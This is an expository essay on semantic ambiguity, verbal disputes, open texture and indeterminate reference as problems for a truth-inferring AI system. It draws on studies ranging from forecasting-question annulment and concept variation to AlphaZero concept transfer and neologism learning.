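People who write forecasting questions try to remove ambiguity in advance. If nobody can determine the answer afterwards, the organisers annul the question. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, had AI agents write 1,499 questions about the last months of 2025 and had other agents resolve them in January 2026. The questions are precise because they name a source and a threshold. For example, one asks whether the US Centers for Disease Control will report at least 2,000 measles cases for 2025 by the end of the year, rather than whether measles is spreading.

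An expert forecaster checked a random 100 of the questions and concluded that three needed to be annulled, all because data were missing (in one case due to a government shutdown) and none because of their wording. Since the sample was only 100 questions, the true rate of wording problems could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence.

Bosse and colleagues estimate that 3.9% of their AI-written questions need annulling for any reason, compared with about 8% on Metaculus, a leading forecasting platform where people write the questions. Experts rejected 12 of the 149 AI-written questions they rated (about 8%) as ambiguous or otherwise flawed, and the three agents that first tried to resolve the full set disagreed on 8.7%. However, some of the agents' disagreements were about facts, because they sometimes relied on a search result without checking the source.

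These rates are low partly because the system was selective. The agents drafted 14,073 questions, and the system kept only 11% after checking for quality, clarity and ease of resolution and removing duplicates. Making a question precise also changes its meaning, because the number of measles cases an agency reports is not the number of people who caught measles. Users of a truth-inferring system could word their questions this carefully, but they could not change the wording of the assertions it learned from.

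### How many meanings does "finch" have?

A statement can seem clear to two people who understand it differently. Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, looked for such differences among 1,799 people in the United States, half of whom answered questions about animals and half about politicians. Each person was given one target, such as "finch", and 36 pairs, and was asked which member of each pair was more similar to the target, for example a whale or a penguin.

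People saw each question twice and gave the same answer both times in 88% of cases. But two people chosen at random were as likely to disagree as to agree. Marti and colleagues used a statistical model to group people with similar answers, allowing for each person's own inconsistency. They concluded that even common nouns have at least 10 to 30 measurably different variants of meaning. The chance that two people shared a variant was 14% to 70% for the animals and 13% to 33% for the politicians. They found similar numbers of variants in a second experiment, in which 1,000 people answered yes-or-no questions such as "Is a finch smart?"

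Marti and colleagues also asked participants how many people out of 100 would give the same answer as they did. Participants typically guessed about two-thirds, whether the true figure was near zero or near 80%, so even those whose answer almost nobody shared tended to think they were in the majority. This is a problem for a system that learns from text, because people who assume that others share their meaning have little reason to explain it.

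However, most of these differences would not change whether an ordinary claim is true. Nearly everyone agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but people disagreed about whether seals are graceful. Two people can have different ideas about seals and still apply the word to the same animals. *Avoiding Conflict* cites evidence that some brain disorders damage either the ability to apply words to things or the ability to draw inferences with them, but not both, which suggests that the two are partly separate.

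Some of these variants are also probably not differences in meaning. Participants disagreed about whether Donald Trump is interesting, but they all had the same man in mind. The experiments measured meaning and belief together, as Davidson would have expected, so they can't show how much of the variation comes from each. Differences in meaning are easier to see at the edges of a category. Marti and colleagues cite William Labov's earlier finding that people draw the line between cups and bowls in different places and disagree most about atypical examples.

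### Do language models notice ambiguity?

In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) tested ten language models on 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, a 2020 dataset whose creators found that over half of the questions in a well-known collection had several plausible answers. For example, "Who played Annie?" has different answers for the 1982, 1999 and 2014 versions. Of the 1,000 questions, 575 were ambiguous, and each of these could be split into 4.3 more specific questions on average. The rate is so high because short questions leave out details, such as a year, that often appear near a written statement.

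When Su and Cardie asked models whether a question was ambiguous, most of them recognised 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones, but they also called many clear questions ambiguous. When the models just had to answer the questions, they rarely mentioned a problem. The model that asked for clarification most often did so on only about 5% of the ambiguous questions. Giving the models relevant Wikipedia passages made their answers more accurate, but they asked for clarification even less often. All ten models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

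False alarms would matter a lot in a large body of text where most statements are clear. Suppose that 5% of statements are ambiguous, and that a model flags 70% of these but also half of the clear ones. Out of 1,000 statements, it would correctly flag 35 and wrongly flag 475, so only about 7% of the flagged statements would be ambiguous. If the system discarded everything the model flagged, it would lose about half of its data and still keep 15 ambiguous statements.

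### What range fits everyday claims?

The table arranges the main results by how much context the readers had and how strict the test was.

| Material | What counted as unsettled | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Questions read alone (Su and Cardie, on the 2020 collection) | Several plausible answers | Over 50% |
| Benchmark statements read alone (Seo and colleagues) | Ambiguous or unverifiable | About 42% |
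| Benchmark statements read with a document (Seo and colleagues) | Any ambiguity in the verdict | At least 9% |
| The same statements | Mainly ambiguous wording | About 3% |
| Chatbot sentences in context (Metropolitansky and Larson) | Readers would not agree on one reading | 1% to 9% |
| Claims that two sites checked (Lee and colleagues) | Different focus, or a real contradiction | 8% |
| The same claims | A real contradiction | 0.1% |
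| AI-written forecasting questions (Bosse and colleagues) | Wording prevented an answer | 0 in 100 |

The first two rows are a poor guide to everyday factual claims, which people usually encounter in context. The other rows suggest that between 1% and 10% of such claims leave careful readers with more than one reading. For a smaller share, probably between 0.1% and 3%, the choice of reading would also reverse the verdict on whether the claim is true. This second range is a rough judgement because no study measured exactly that. The rates are probably higher for health advice from laypeople, descriptions of feelings and political half-truths.

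None of the studies measured Quine's indeterminacy. They could detect an ambiguity only if a person or a model noticed it, or if two of them gave different answers. A rival reading like "undetached rabbit part" would never show up either way. People who share a language also share habits that lead them to the same reading, so their agreement doesn't prove that the evidence rules out every other reading. This hardly matters for everyday purposes, as long as the system picks the reading that people share.

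The samples are also far too small for decisions that depend on tiny probabilities, such as the chance that "flush the tank" means emptying it into the river. To show with 95% confidence that a system misreads fewer than one instruction in a million, its designers would have to check about three million instructions without finding a mistake.

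## Can a system tell a disagreement about facts from one about words?

A system can often tell a disagreement about facts from one about words if the people who disagree have also discussed the subject using other words. It can't do so just by counting how many sources take each side.

Suppose sixty sources write that almonds are healthy and forty write that they are not. On a one-meaning model, all of them use "healthy" to mean good for people in the long run, so one side is wrong about almonds. On a two-meaning model, the sixty use the word in that sense, but the forty use it to mean low in calories. All hundred sources are then right if almonds are good for people in the long run but high in calories.

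Both models can fit the count equally well. On the one-meaning model, each source has a 60% chance of saying yes if almonds are healthy and sources are right 60% of the time. On the two-meaning model, each has a 60% chance of saying yes if 60% of people use the first sense. Either way,

chance of a 60–40 split = 100! ÷ (60! × 40!) × 0.6⁶⁰ × 0.4⁴⁰ ≈ 8%

The tie does not depend on choosing 60% after seeing the count. The system could start the one-meaning model with even odds that almonds are healthy and treat every accuracy from 50% to 100% as equally likely. For the two-meaning model, it could treat every mix of the two senses as equally likely. Each model then gives every possible split, from 100–0 to 0–100, a 1 in 101 chance, so the likelihood ratio is one whatever the count, and more sources would not change it.

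The two models still lead to different answers. Under the one-meaning model, a 60–40 split among independent sources makes it about 98% likely that almonds are healthy. A user who wants to lose weight and takes "healthy" to mean low in calories would get a wrong answer with high confidence.

### Which further statements help

The sources may also have written about avocados, which are high in calories too. The two-meaning model predicts that a source that says almonds aren't healthy will nearly always say the same about avocados. The one-meaning model predicts that, if mistakes are independent, a source's answer about almonds won't help predict its answer about avocados. If 95 of the hundred sources give the same answer about both foods, the avocado answers favour the two-meaning model by almost 70 bits, assuming that sources make mistakes 5% of the time under that model. Even if a second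 sense of "healthy" takes 20 extra bits to describe, the two-meaning model is still ahead by almost 50 bits.

This rules out scattered mistakes, but the forty sources could all share one mistake. If they believe that high-calorie foods damage the heart, they will deny that almonds and avocados are healthy, even though they mean the same thing by "healthy" as everyone else. The table compares what they would then say about other things with what they would say if they used "healthy" to mean low-calorie.

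| Further statement | If the forty share a false belief | If the forty use another sense |
|---|---|---|
| "Avocados are healthy" | They deny it | They deny it |
| "Almonds are high in calories" | They accept it | They accept it |
| "Diet cola is healthy" | They probably deny it | They accept it |
| "Almonds are good for the heart" | They deny it | Most accept it |

The first two statements don't help to choose between the explanations, however often they occur. The last is the most useful because it gives evidence of the belief without using the disputed word.

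### Barring the disputed word

In *Verbal Disputes*, Chalmers turns this idea into a general test. He counts a dispute as verbal if the parties disagree about what some word means and the dispute arises wholly from that disagreement. His first example comes from the philosopher William James. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the trunk stays between them. Does the man go round the squirrel? He does if "go round" means being north of it, then east, south and west, but not if it means being in front of it, then to one side, behind it and to the other side. Once people distinguish these two meanings, they have nothing left to argue about.

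To apply the test, the parties stop using the disputed word and look for another sentence they disagree about, where the new disagreement is part of the old one. As a rough guide, it is part of the old one if settling the new sentence, either way, would lead reasonable people to agree on the original. The dispute is at least partly about facts if they find such a sentence, and probably about the word if they can't.

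In *Moby-Dick*, the narrator Ishmael insists that a whale is a fish, but also says that it has lungs and warm blood, unlike other fish. If he and the biologist Linnaeus had to avoid the word "fish", they might find nothing to disagree about. Neither would have to define "fish", which helps because most words have no clear definition. When each side offers a definition, Chalmers suggests replacing the word with two new ones. The almond sources could discuss whether almonds are "healthy₁" (good for people in the long run) and whether they are "healthy₂" (low in calories), and would probably agree about both.

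One of Chalmers's variations on the squirrel case fits neither model. Both parties intend to use "go round" as their community does, and the community has a single meaning for it. They therefore mean the same thing by it, and one of them has said something false, but the mistake is about English, not the squirrel. The forty almond sources could be wrong in this way too. If so, a system should trust them less on how people use "healthy", but no less on nutrition.

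Sources can also use the same words but mean different things. Some of the sixty sources that call almonds healthy might mean that almonds are rich in protein, and others that they contain no additives. Counting all sixty as support for a single claim would exaggerate the support for it.

### Could a program run the test on text?

A program could run a statistical version of the test. If sources split 60–40 on whether almonds are healthy, the program starts with 0.97 bits of uncertainty about a given source's answer. It could collect the source's other statements, leave out any that contain "healthy" or a synonym, and measure how much the rest reduce that uncertainty. If a source's opinion on heart disease nearly always predicts its answer, the dispute is probably about heart disease. If nothing relevant predicts the answer, the dispute may be about the word "healthy".

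But something can predict people's answers without being part of what they disagree about. People who write about dieting might use "healthy" to mean low-calorie, for example, so an interest in dieting would predict their answers. Chalmers discusses a similar problem, in which two people disagree about whether Pluto is a planet. If both accept the authority of the astronomical society's president over the word, they might settle the matter by agreeing on who the president is. Chalmers excludes such cases because they settle the dispute only by settling what the word means. A program that relied on correlations would also need some way to exclude such cases.

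Missing text is a bigger problem. Most people who write that almonds are unhealthy never say what they think about almonds and heart disease. If their writing shows no factual disagreement, there may be none, or nobody may have written it down. A person running the test could ask them. A trained predictor could estimate what they would have said, but the estimate would depend on how the predictor already interprets them, which is what the test was supposed to check.

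Chalmers says the test is not a mechanical procedure. It depends on recognising whether the new disagreement is itself verbal, and if that is unclear, the parties have to bar more words and try again. The almond dispute would probably soon come down to measurements of calories and records of heart attacks. A program could use the test to show that a dispute is partly factual, by finding the underlying disagreement. Failing to find one would be much weaker evidence that the dispute is verbal.

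### When people argue about how to use a word

People sometimes keep arguing even though they know they agree on the facts. Plunkett and Sundell (2013), in *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms*, describe two cooks, Oscar and Callie, who have just tasted a chili. Oscar says that it is spicy and Callie says that it isn't. They agree about how it tastes but have different thresholds for "spicy", and each says something true by their own threshold. They argue because cooks tend to stop adding spice once everyone calls a dish spicy, and Callie wants to add more.

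Plunkett and Sundell call this a metalinguistic negotiation, a dispute in which people use a word in conflicting ways to promote their views about how to use it. It differs from a dispute about how people already use a word. Suppose a visitor asks what counts as tall in some country, and a local points to a man and says "He is tall". Someone who objects may be correcting the local's account of how people there use the word. Oscar and Callie are not reporting a threshold that anyone has already set.

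Neither of the almond models fits this kind of dispute. The one-meaning model makes one of the cooks wrong about the chili. The two-meaning model correctly makes both statements true, but leaves out the cooks' disagreement over whether "spicy" should cover this chili. Parents could have the same kind of dispute about almonds if a school allowed only healthy snacks. They might agree on every fact about almonds and still argue over the word "healthy", because it would decide whether the school could sell them.

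A system could add a third model in which the truth variable is "we should call this chili spicy". It would then need to estimate whether claims about what people should do are true, which is harder than estimating how hot a chili is.

It is unclear how often the third model applies. In *Varieties of Metalinguistic Negotiation* (2023), Plunkett and Sundell say they have rarely tried to prove that a particular dispute is a negotiation, and have usually argued only that this is a plausible account of it. Their examples include disputes over whether waterboarding is torture and whether whales are fish. Marques objects in *What Metalinguistic Negotiations Can't Do* that such negotiations are neither necessary nor sufficient for genuine disputes about values. If she is right, a system that treated every dispute about values as a negotiation over words would miss some of what people disagree about.

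### The president's suit

Chalmers allows that a verbal question can matter if something depends on it, such as a prize that pays out only if the man goes round the squirrel. A similar case arose in 2025 on Polymarket, a website where people bet cryptocurrency on yes-or-no questions. The question was whether Ukrainian president Volodymyr Zelenskyy would wear a suit before July.

Accrue's *Will Zelenskyy wear a suit before July?* reproduces the rules. The answer would be "Yes" if authentic photos or video, both taken and released between 22 May and 30 June 2025, showed Zelenskyy "wearing a suit", and "No" otherwise. The outcome would be based on "a consensus of credible reporting". The rules did not define "suit".

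On 24 June, Zelenskyy attended a NATO event in a jacket and trousers that appeared to be made from the same fabric. Protos' *Polymarket suitgate* calls their shape somewhat less traditional than classic Western tailoring. Everyone could see the photographs. Major news outlets, including the BBC, called the outfit a suit, according to Protos' *Polymarket’s $58M Zelenskyy suit bet will be decided today*.

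Polymarket leaves disputed outcomes to UMA, a separate system in which holders of a cryptocurrency token vote. The Defiant's *Polymarket Caught in Crossfire Over Zelenskyy Suit Bet* reports that UMA had decided in May that a similar outfit, which Zelenskyy wore to a meeting in Rome, was not a suit. UMA then voted three times on this market. Polymarket Guide's *Market Resolution and Response* gives the share for "Yes" as 7.26% in the dispute of 25 June, 6.00% in that of 30 June and 5.44% in that of 4 July. The market resolved to "No" on 8 July, after $242 million in trades. This total counts every trade, so it is larger than the amount people finally won or lost. Shortly before the last decision, 404 Media wrote that more than $160 million was at stake.

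If the bettors had agreed not to use the word "suit", they would have had little left to dispute about the clothes. The rules also raised a factual question about what credible journalists had reported. A system with a good archive of communication acts could count the articles that called the outfit a suit, but it would still have to decide which outlets were credible and how much agreement amounted to a consensus.

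A system that learned from the headlines would probably conclude that Zelenskyy wore a suit, and one that learned from the votes would conclude that he didn't. The votes are poor evidence of what most people mean by "suit", because UMA weighted them by how many tokens each voter had committed. The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves* reports that some users also accused large token holders of manipulating the result. But voters could reasonably have wanted to follow the May decision, since bettors may have relied on it.

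Translation made the question harder. In February, a reporter at the White House had asked Zelenskyy why he wasn't wearing a suit, and he had said he would wear a "kostium" after the war. Polymarket Guide's *Market Overview* points out that this Ukrainian word can also mean a uniform or a coordinated outfit. Anyone who used his promise to decide what counted as a suit would first have had to choose a translation.

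Chalmers thinks people can settle who wins a prize like the one about the squirrel by finding out how speakers use the words. That works if everyone uses them the same way. Here, people disagreed about whether "suit" covers exactly the kind of outfit Zelenskyy wore, so the result depended on who had the authority to decide.

### Moral words on another planet

Moral disagreements are harder to classify because philosophers dispute whether the people involved mean the same thing. The best-known example is Moral Twin Earth, a thought experiment by Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons. They use it to argue against the theory that a moral word like "right" refers to whichever natural property causes people to use it as they do. *Moral Twin Earth* (2011), a blog post, gives the example of maximising happiness. On this theory, if that property governs our praise and blame, "right" refers to it.

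Now imagine a planet like Earth except that a different property, such as conformity to certain duties, governs the use of moral words. A visitor from Earth says that it is right to break a promise if this makes people happier overall, and a local says that it isn't. According to the theory, they mean different things by "right", and both may be telling the truth. Horgan and Timmons think this is clearly wrong, because the two people really disagree. They conclude that "right" has the same meaning on both planets even though different properties govern its use, and that the theory is therefore false.

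*A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth* reports that many philosophers consider the objection fatal to any version of the theory it applies to. But moral realists, who think moral claims can be objectively true, have several replies. *Return to Moral Twin Earth* (2002) argues that Horgan and Timmons left too much out of the example, which becomes less convincing once someone fills in the details. It also suggests a compromise, in which "right" refers to a natural property but the final "ought" before an action expresses an attitude. The visitor and the local could then mean different things by "right" and still disagree about what to do. *Exploring Intuitions on Moral Twin Earth*, by Horgan and Timmons, defends the original intuition against another critic, Jorn Sonderholm, who had tried to explain it away.

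Plunkett and Sundell question whether disagreement shows shared meaning. The visitor and the local could mean different things by "right" and still disagree about how to use the word, just as the cooks disagreed about "spicy". This seems a good reply to the argument as it stands. The sense that two people disagree is evidence that they are in conflict about something, but much weaker evidence about what their words mean.

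Chalmers's test doesn't help with disputes about the most basic concepts. Suppose a follower of Kant and someone who judges acts by their consequences agree on every non-moral fact about an act, but disagree about whether it is right. If they bar the word "right", they can still argue about what people ought to do. If they bar "ought" and every other moral word, they can no longer state their disagreement. For most words, that would suggest a verbal dispute, but Chalmers thinks it more plausible that they have reached "bedrock", a concept so basic that no simpler words can express the dispute. He treats "conscious" and "exist" as other possible cases. The test gives the same result for a bedrock dispute as for a purely verbal one, so a program that relied on it could treat the deepest disagreements as merely verbal.

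A truth-inferring system trained on text from both planets would have at least three possible explanations: Earth is right about morality, Twin Earth is right, or the two planets use "right" differently. All three could predict the same text, so the choice would depend on the prior. A prior that favoured shared meanings would count against the third explanation. If the system also treated sources as independent and usually right, it would favour whichever planet had more sources. With sixty sources from Earth and forty from Twin Earth, the almond calculation would make it 98% confident in Earth's morality.

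### Does Scientist AI avoid taking sides?

Bengio and colleagues discuss the objection that their design has to take sides on such questions, because the step that converts text into training data must assume either that contested claims are true or false, or that they are neither. Philosophers called non-cognitivists hold that moral sentences are neither, which is itself a controversial view. Bengio and colleagues reply that the record "A said 'torture is wrong'" is a plain fact whether or not moral claims can be true or false. They add that even if moral claims can be, the system is not guaranteed to find the moral truth, and neither are human scientists.

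This answer works well for the records, because everyone can agree about what A said, just as everyone could agree about what Zelenskyy wore. But the design also requires a truth variable for every asserted claim, which requires first identifying the utterances that assert a claim about the world.

The definition of a communication act leaves open whether a sentence counts as a claim about the world. A record states that someone uttered something, "possibly identified as a stated claim about a property of the world". The recorded words are neutral about whether moral sentences can be true or false, but labeling them means taking a position. If the conversion identifies "torture is wrong" as a claim, the system gets a truth variable for it and has to estimate its probability, which treats moral sentences as true or false. If the conversion handles it like "Red is the best color", the system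 doesn't need a truth variable for it and may not have one, which treats the sentence much as a non-cognitivist would.

A system can't get the label from grammar, because "The chili is spicy" and "Torture is wrong" both have the form of ordinary claims. Bengio and colleagues suggest turning unsuitable sentences into valid ones by adding context, as in "Yoshua prefers the color red over others". This works well for colours. But rewriting "torture is wrong" as "A disapproves of torture" would replace a moral claim with a psychological one, and many people who make moral claims would say that isn't what they meant. For "almonds are healthy", adding context means choosing between the two senses, which is what the system was supposed to work out.

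The system could treat the label as uncertain and assign a probability that a sentence has a determinate truth value. Nothing in the published design prevents this. For moral sentences, however, that probability would depend on an unsettled philosophical dispute, and the evidence would again be mostly people's assertions.

Bengio and colleagues guarantee accuracy only for claims with a determinate truth value. This limit is honest, but a user needs to know when it applies. Suppose that the system gives the two almond models equal weight, as it might if it had only the count. On the one-meaning model, almonds are 98% likely to be healthy. On the two-meaning model, if the user is like the sources, there is a 60% chance that she means the sense in which almonds are healthy. The answer is then

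0.5 × 98% + 0.5 × 60% = 79%

Much of the doubt behind the 79% is about what she is asking, but she would probably read it as the chance that some fact about almonds holds. Semantic coverage would require the system to treat both meanings of her question as possible, but she couldn't tell from a single percentage whether it had done so.

A user can avoid the problem by asking whether people who eat almonds have fewer heart attacks, or how many calories almonds contain. Both questions have determinate answers, so the guarantee could apply to them. Someone who wants to know whether torture is wrong can ask how much suffering it causes and how often it produces false confessions, but she can't ask her original question without using a moral word.

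## What happens when a new concept outruns past usage?

Even when people have agreed on every use of a word so far, those uses can leave open whether it applies to something unexpected. "Healthy" and "suit", by contrast, caused trouble because people already used them differently.

Shapiro and Roberts (2019), in *Open Texture and Analyticity*, call a word open-textured if there could be an object for which neither the word's established use nor the facts about the object determine whether the word applies. The Austrian philosopher Friedrich Waismann used the term "open texture" in 1945. Suppose someone says there is a cat next door, goes to look, and strokes it until it purrs. If the animal later grows to a gigantic size, or dies and comes back to life, it could be a cat with extraordinary properties or a member of a new species.

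The philosopher Simon Blackburn gave a more realistic example than gigantic cats. For most of history, the woman who produced the egg was also the woman who carried the child. Doctors can now transfer one woman's egg to another, and the word "mother" doesn't determine which of them is the mother. A system trained only on text from 1900 could not have determined this, because every sentence about mothers in that text fits both readings equally well.

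Waismann distinguished open texture from vagueness. "Tall" is vague, but people who need a sharper word can agree to use it only for men at least 1.835 metres tall. They can't remove open texture in advance this way, because they don't know where the gaps are. Shapiro and Roberts describe three ways to handle a case once it comes up. The community can decide whether the word applies, the word can acquire two senses, or people can coin new terms such as "gestational mother".

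Many philosophers think that some scientific words avoid this problem. According to Hilary Putnam and Saul Kripke, "gold" refers to whatever shares the underlying nature of the samples that people call gold, even if nobody yet knows what that nature is. On this view, scientists can discover whether a strange new metal is gold. Waismann imagined such a metal, which passes every chemical test for gold but gives off a new kind of radiation. Shapiro and Roberts take no side on whether nature has its own divisions, but they point out that it is hard to tell which words speakers intend to follow such divisions. For example, cooks group tomatoes with lettuce, while biologists have more reason to group them with oranges.

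*Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* objects that Waismann did not properly separate questions about meaning from questions about knowledge, which is the same distinction as that between indeterminacy and underdetermination. Better instruments might settle the question about the metal, but no test on the two women would show which of them the word "mother" meant in 1900.

### The islanders and the aeroplane

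The philosopher Mark Wilson imagined islanders who have never seen an aeroplane. When one flies over, they call it a great silver bird, and from then on they count aeroplanes as birds. If they had first found the same plane on the ground in the jungle, with people living in it, they would have called it a great silver house and denied that it was a bird. In both versions, the islanders think they are simply using an old word correctly. Their earlier usage favours neither version, and the difference comes from how they happened to come across the plane.

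Suppose a truth-inferring system had learned the islanders' language before the plane arrived, and someone asked it whether aeroplanes are birds. If the system assigned a 70% probability to the islanders seeing their first plane in the air, it could predict with 70% confidence that they would call planes birds. This would be a sensible forecast of what they would say, but not the probability that planes are birds, because there is no fact of the matter yet.

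The system would also have trouble with older statements. The islanders' grandparents all agreed that birds have feathers. If "bird" now covers aeroplanes, that sentence is false, but it would be odd to conclude that the grandparents were wrong about birds. Physics has a real case like this.

### Two quantities called "mass"

Isaac Newton believed that a body's mass is the same at any speed, and that its momentum is its mass multiplied by its velocity. Einstein's theory of relativity has no quantity that fits both beliefs, if "momentum" and "velocity" keep their ordinary senses. It has two quantities that fit one each. Rest mass is the same at any speed. Relativistic mass grows as the body speeds up:

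relativistic mass = rest mass ÷ √(1 − v²/c²)

Here v is the body's speed and c is the speed of light. At 60% of the speed of light, a body with a rest mass of 1 kilogram has a relativistic mass of 1.25 kilograms. Its momentum is 1.25 kilograms times its velocity.

In *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973), the American philosopher Hartry Field asked whether Newton's word "mass" referred to relativistic mass or rest mass. Newton's beliefs don't settle it, because each quantity makes one of his central beliefs true and the other false. His measurements don't settle it either, because at the speed the Earth moves round the sun, about 30 kilometres a second, the two quantities differ by only about five parts in a billion. Later usage doesn't help, because physicists after Einstein used "mass" for both. One could say that Newton's word referred to nothing, but then he would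 not even have been right that the sun has more mass than the Earth.

Field concluded that no fact determines which of the two quantities Newton's "mass" refers to. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the word as partially referring to both. A word partially denotes several things, in Field's sense, if they are equally good candidates for what it refers to. To evaluate a sentence, we give the word one candidate throughout, check whether the result is true, and repeat this for the other candidates. The sentence is true if it is true for every candidate, false if it is false for every candidate, and otherwise neither.

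| Newtonian sentence | With rest mass | With relativistic mass | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sun has more mass than the Earth | True | True | True |
| A body's mass is the same at any speed | True | False | Neither |
| Momentum is mass times velocity | False | True | Neither |
| The two previous sentences are both true | False | False | False |

In the last row, neither of Newton's two beliefs is false, but the combination is, because no single quantity satisfies both. Partial denotation is therefore more than a charitable way to read Newton.

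Field's method also helps a system judge old sources. A system that reads "mass" as rest mass would give Newton credit for the second sentence and mark him down for the third, and do the reverse if it read the word as relativistic mass. Field's method doesn't choose between the two readings, so the system's estimate of Newton's reliability doesn't depend on an arbitrary choice.

### Replies to Field

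In *Theory-Dependent Terms*, Papineau (1996) accepts that nothing seems to determine which parts of a theory define its terms, but he argues that this is usually harmless because an imprecise definition doesn't usually leave a word's reference indeterminate. For example, physicists might define an electron by its charge or by its role in atoms, but both definitions pick out the same particles. This is a good reason to expect few cases like "mass", but the problem remains for "mass" itself, because two of Newton's assumptions pick out different quantities.

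Someone could also argue that Newton meant rest mass. In relativity, four-dimensional momentum equals rest mass multiplied by four-dimensional velocity. If Newton's "momentum" and "velocity" referred to these, rest mass would make both of his beliefs true. But four-dimensional velocity uses time measured by a clock moving with the body, and Newton assumed that all clocks agree. The argument therefore settles what "mass" meant by making a similar choice about "velocity", much as Quine's linguists could keep one translation by adjusting another.

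More practically, Rivat (2025) suggests in *How theoretical terms effectively refer* that we judge whether a term in physics refers by looking only at the range in which its theory is accurate. Newton's theory is accurate at low speeds, where the two masses are almost equal. This supports the view that his word "mass" referred to something, but it does little to help us choose between the two masses, because they are hardest to tell apart in that range. Hao, in *Refining the Causal Descriptivist Theory for Scientific Terms*, argues that a description of what a term refers to can stay exactly true when theories change if it includes the conditions of the experiment. A system could apply this to a truth variable by recording the speeds at which people had tested a claim.

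The historian of science Thomas Kuhn objected to this kind of approach because he held that some statements of an old theory can't be expressed in the language of its successor. He thought Quine's arguments support the conclusion that there is no exact translation just as well as the conclusion that there are many. If he was right about "mass", then replacing it with either "rest mass" or "relativistic mass" misrepresents Newton's sentences. Even so, an engineer who wants to know where a rocket will land can use either one.

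### Why a puzzle about every word is less of a problem

Kripke described a puzzle he found in Ludwig Wittgenstein's work that seems to make every word like "mass". Imagine someone who has never added numbers as large as 57. Asked for 68 + 57, she says 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant "quus". The quus of two numbers is their sum if both are below 57, and otherwise it is 5. So, the sceptic says, 5 is the answer that fits her past use. All her past answers fit both rules. If she says she had a general method in mind, such as counting, the sceptic can reinterpret "counting" in the same way.

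Kripke's sceptic concludes that there is no fact about which rule she meant. The argument doesn't depend on anything special about addition, so it would apply to every word, including words for which nobody takes a rival meaning seriously. Field's claim is much narrower. It requires two specific quantities that each fit part of what Newton said, and "sun" and "Earth" can keep their ordinary meanings even if the meaning of "mass" is disputed.

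A working system can mostly ignore "quus". The rule takes longer to describe than addition, so a simplicity prior counts against it, and the next person to add 68 and 57 will say 125. The rival readings that cause trouble are those that competent speakers would adopt or defend once they had thought about the new case. "Genetic mother" and "gestational mother" are two such readings of "mother". Both are short and fit the old usage, and people with a stake in the answer will argue for each.

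This reply assumes that people and the system find the same readings natural. In *Concept Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) mention an image classifier that had learned to label pictures "wolf" if they had snow in the background. No person would read "wolf" as "snow", but this was the simplest rule that worked for the classifier. They argue that using the same word is therefore not enough to show that a person and a machine share a concept. This is even harder to show when the concept began in the machine and people have no word for it.

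### Chess ideas without names

Google DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and became far stronger than any human player. It did not study human games, so it may have developed ideas that people lack. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to extract some of these ideas and teach them to grandmasters (*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, 2025).

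The researchers represented each concept as a direction in AlphaZero's internal activations. AlphaZero explores many possible continuations when it chooses a move, and they looked for directions that consistently separated the continuation it preferred from those it rejected. They then tried to teach each concept to an early version of AlphaZero that did poorly on positions involving it. This step removed 97.6% of the candidates. They removed 27.1% of the rest because they could reconstruct those concepts just as well from human games as from AlphaZero's own.

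Four grandmasters, all winners of world championship titles, then solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions to them, and solved a new set that involved the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The grandmasters' scores rose from 0 to 5 out of 12, from 4 to 7 out of 12, from 3 to 5 out of 12, and from 6 out of 16 to 7 out of 15. Overall, the share of correct answers rose from 25% to 47%. Scores went up on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and went down on two.

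In one puzzle, AlphaZero moves a bishop forward to provoke Black into pushing a pawn, then retreats the bishop to the square the grandmaster would have chosen straight away. The pawn's new position exposes Black's king, which makes a queen sacrifice possible a few moves later. The grandmaster called the idea "clever" and improved from zero to two out of four on puzzles of this kind. Yet Schut and colleagues admit that it may not be clear what the examples of this concept have in common. The grandmasters never saw a name or description for any concept, and the researchers note that a truly new one may need a new term.

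The scores are evidence that the grandmasters learned something useful, but not that they learned AlphaZero's concepts. They might have learned a more general lesson, such as to look for strange moves. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility, though they think players at this level already look for such moves. Testing the grandmasters on concepts they had not studied would have helped distinguish the two explanations. The researchers did make a similar comparison with the early version of AlphaZero, which improved much more after training on examples of a concept than after training on random positions.

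Each stage also had only about four puzzles per concept. If a grandmaster's idea led to AlphaZero's move in 80% of the relevant positions, the chance of it giving the right move in all four puzzles would be 0.8⁴, or 41%, so even a perfect score would be weak evidence that the grandmaster's idea was the same as AlphaZero's. Wrong answers are not conclusive either. An earlier version of the study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), reports that grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but played something else.

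### New words for a model's concepts

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, propose inventing words for ideas that people and AI systems don't share. They argue that long descriptions in ordinary English are not an adequate substitute, because people would find it hard to talk about houses if they had to describe one every time, and could not form words like "houseboat". They also think a new word guards against wishful thinking, because calling something inside a model "sentiment" encourages researchers to assume it matches the human concept.

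One method adds a new word to a language model's vocabulary. Training adjusts only the list of numbers that represents the word, until prompts that contain it produce the desired kind of answer. In one experiment, researchers had a model called Gemma rate its own answers, and trained a word on the difference between those it rated highest and lowest. When they asked for answers that were "extremely" this word, Gemma rated them 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 when they asked for answers that were "extremely not" this word. The word had captured some of what Gemma rated as good, although the difference was small.

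*Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger test, in which the researchers trained new words for seven simple concepts, such as short answers, flattery and wrong answers. On average, the words moved the model's behaviour 92% of the way from its usual answers to the training examples. They then asked the model what each word meant, had another model summarise its replies, and used the summary in place of the word. This worked almost as well, moving the behaviour 83% of the way.

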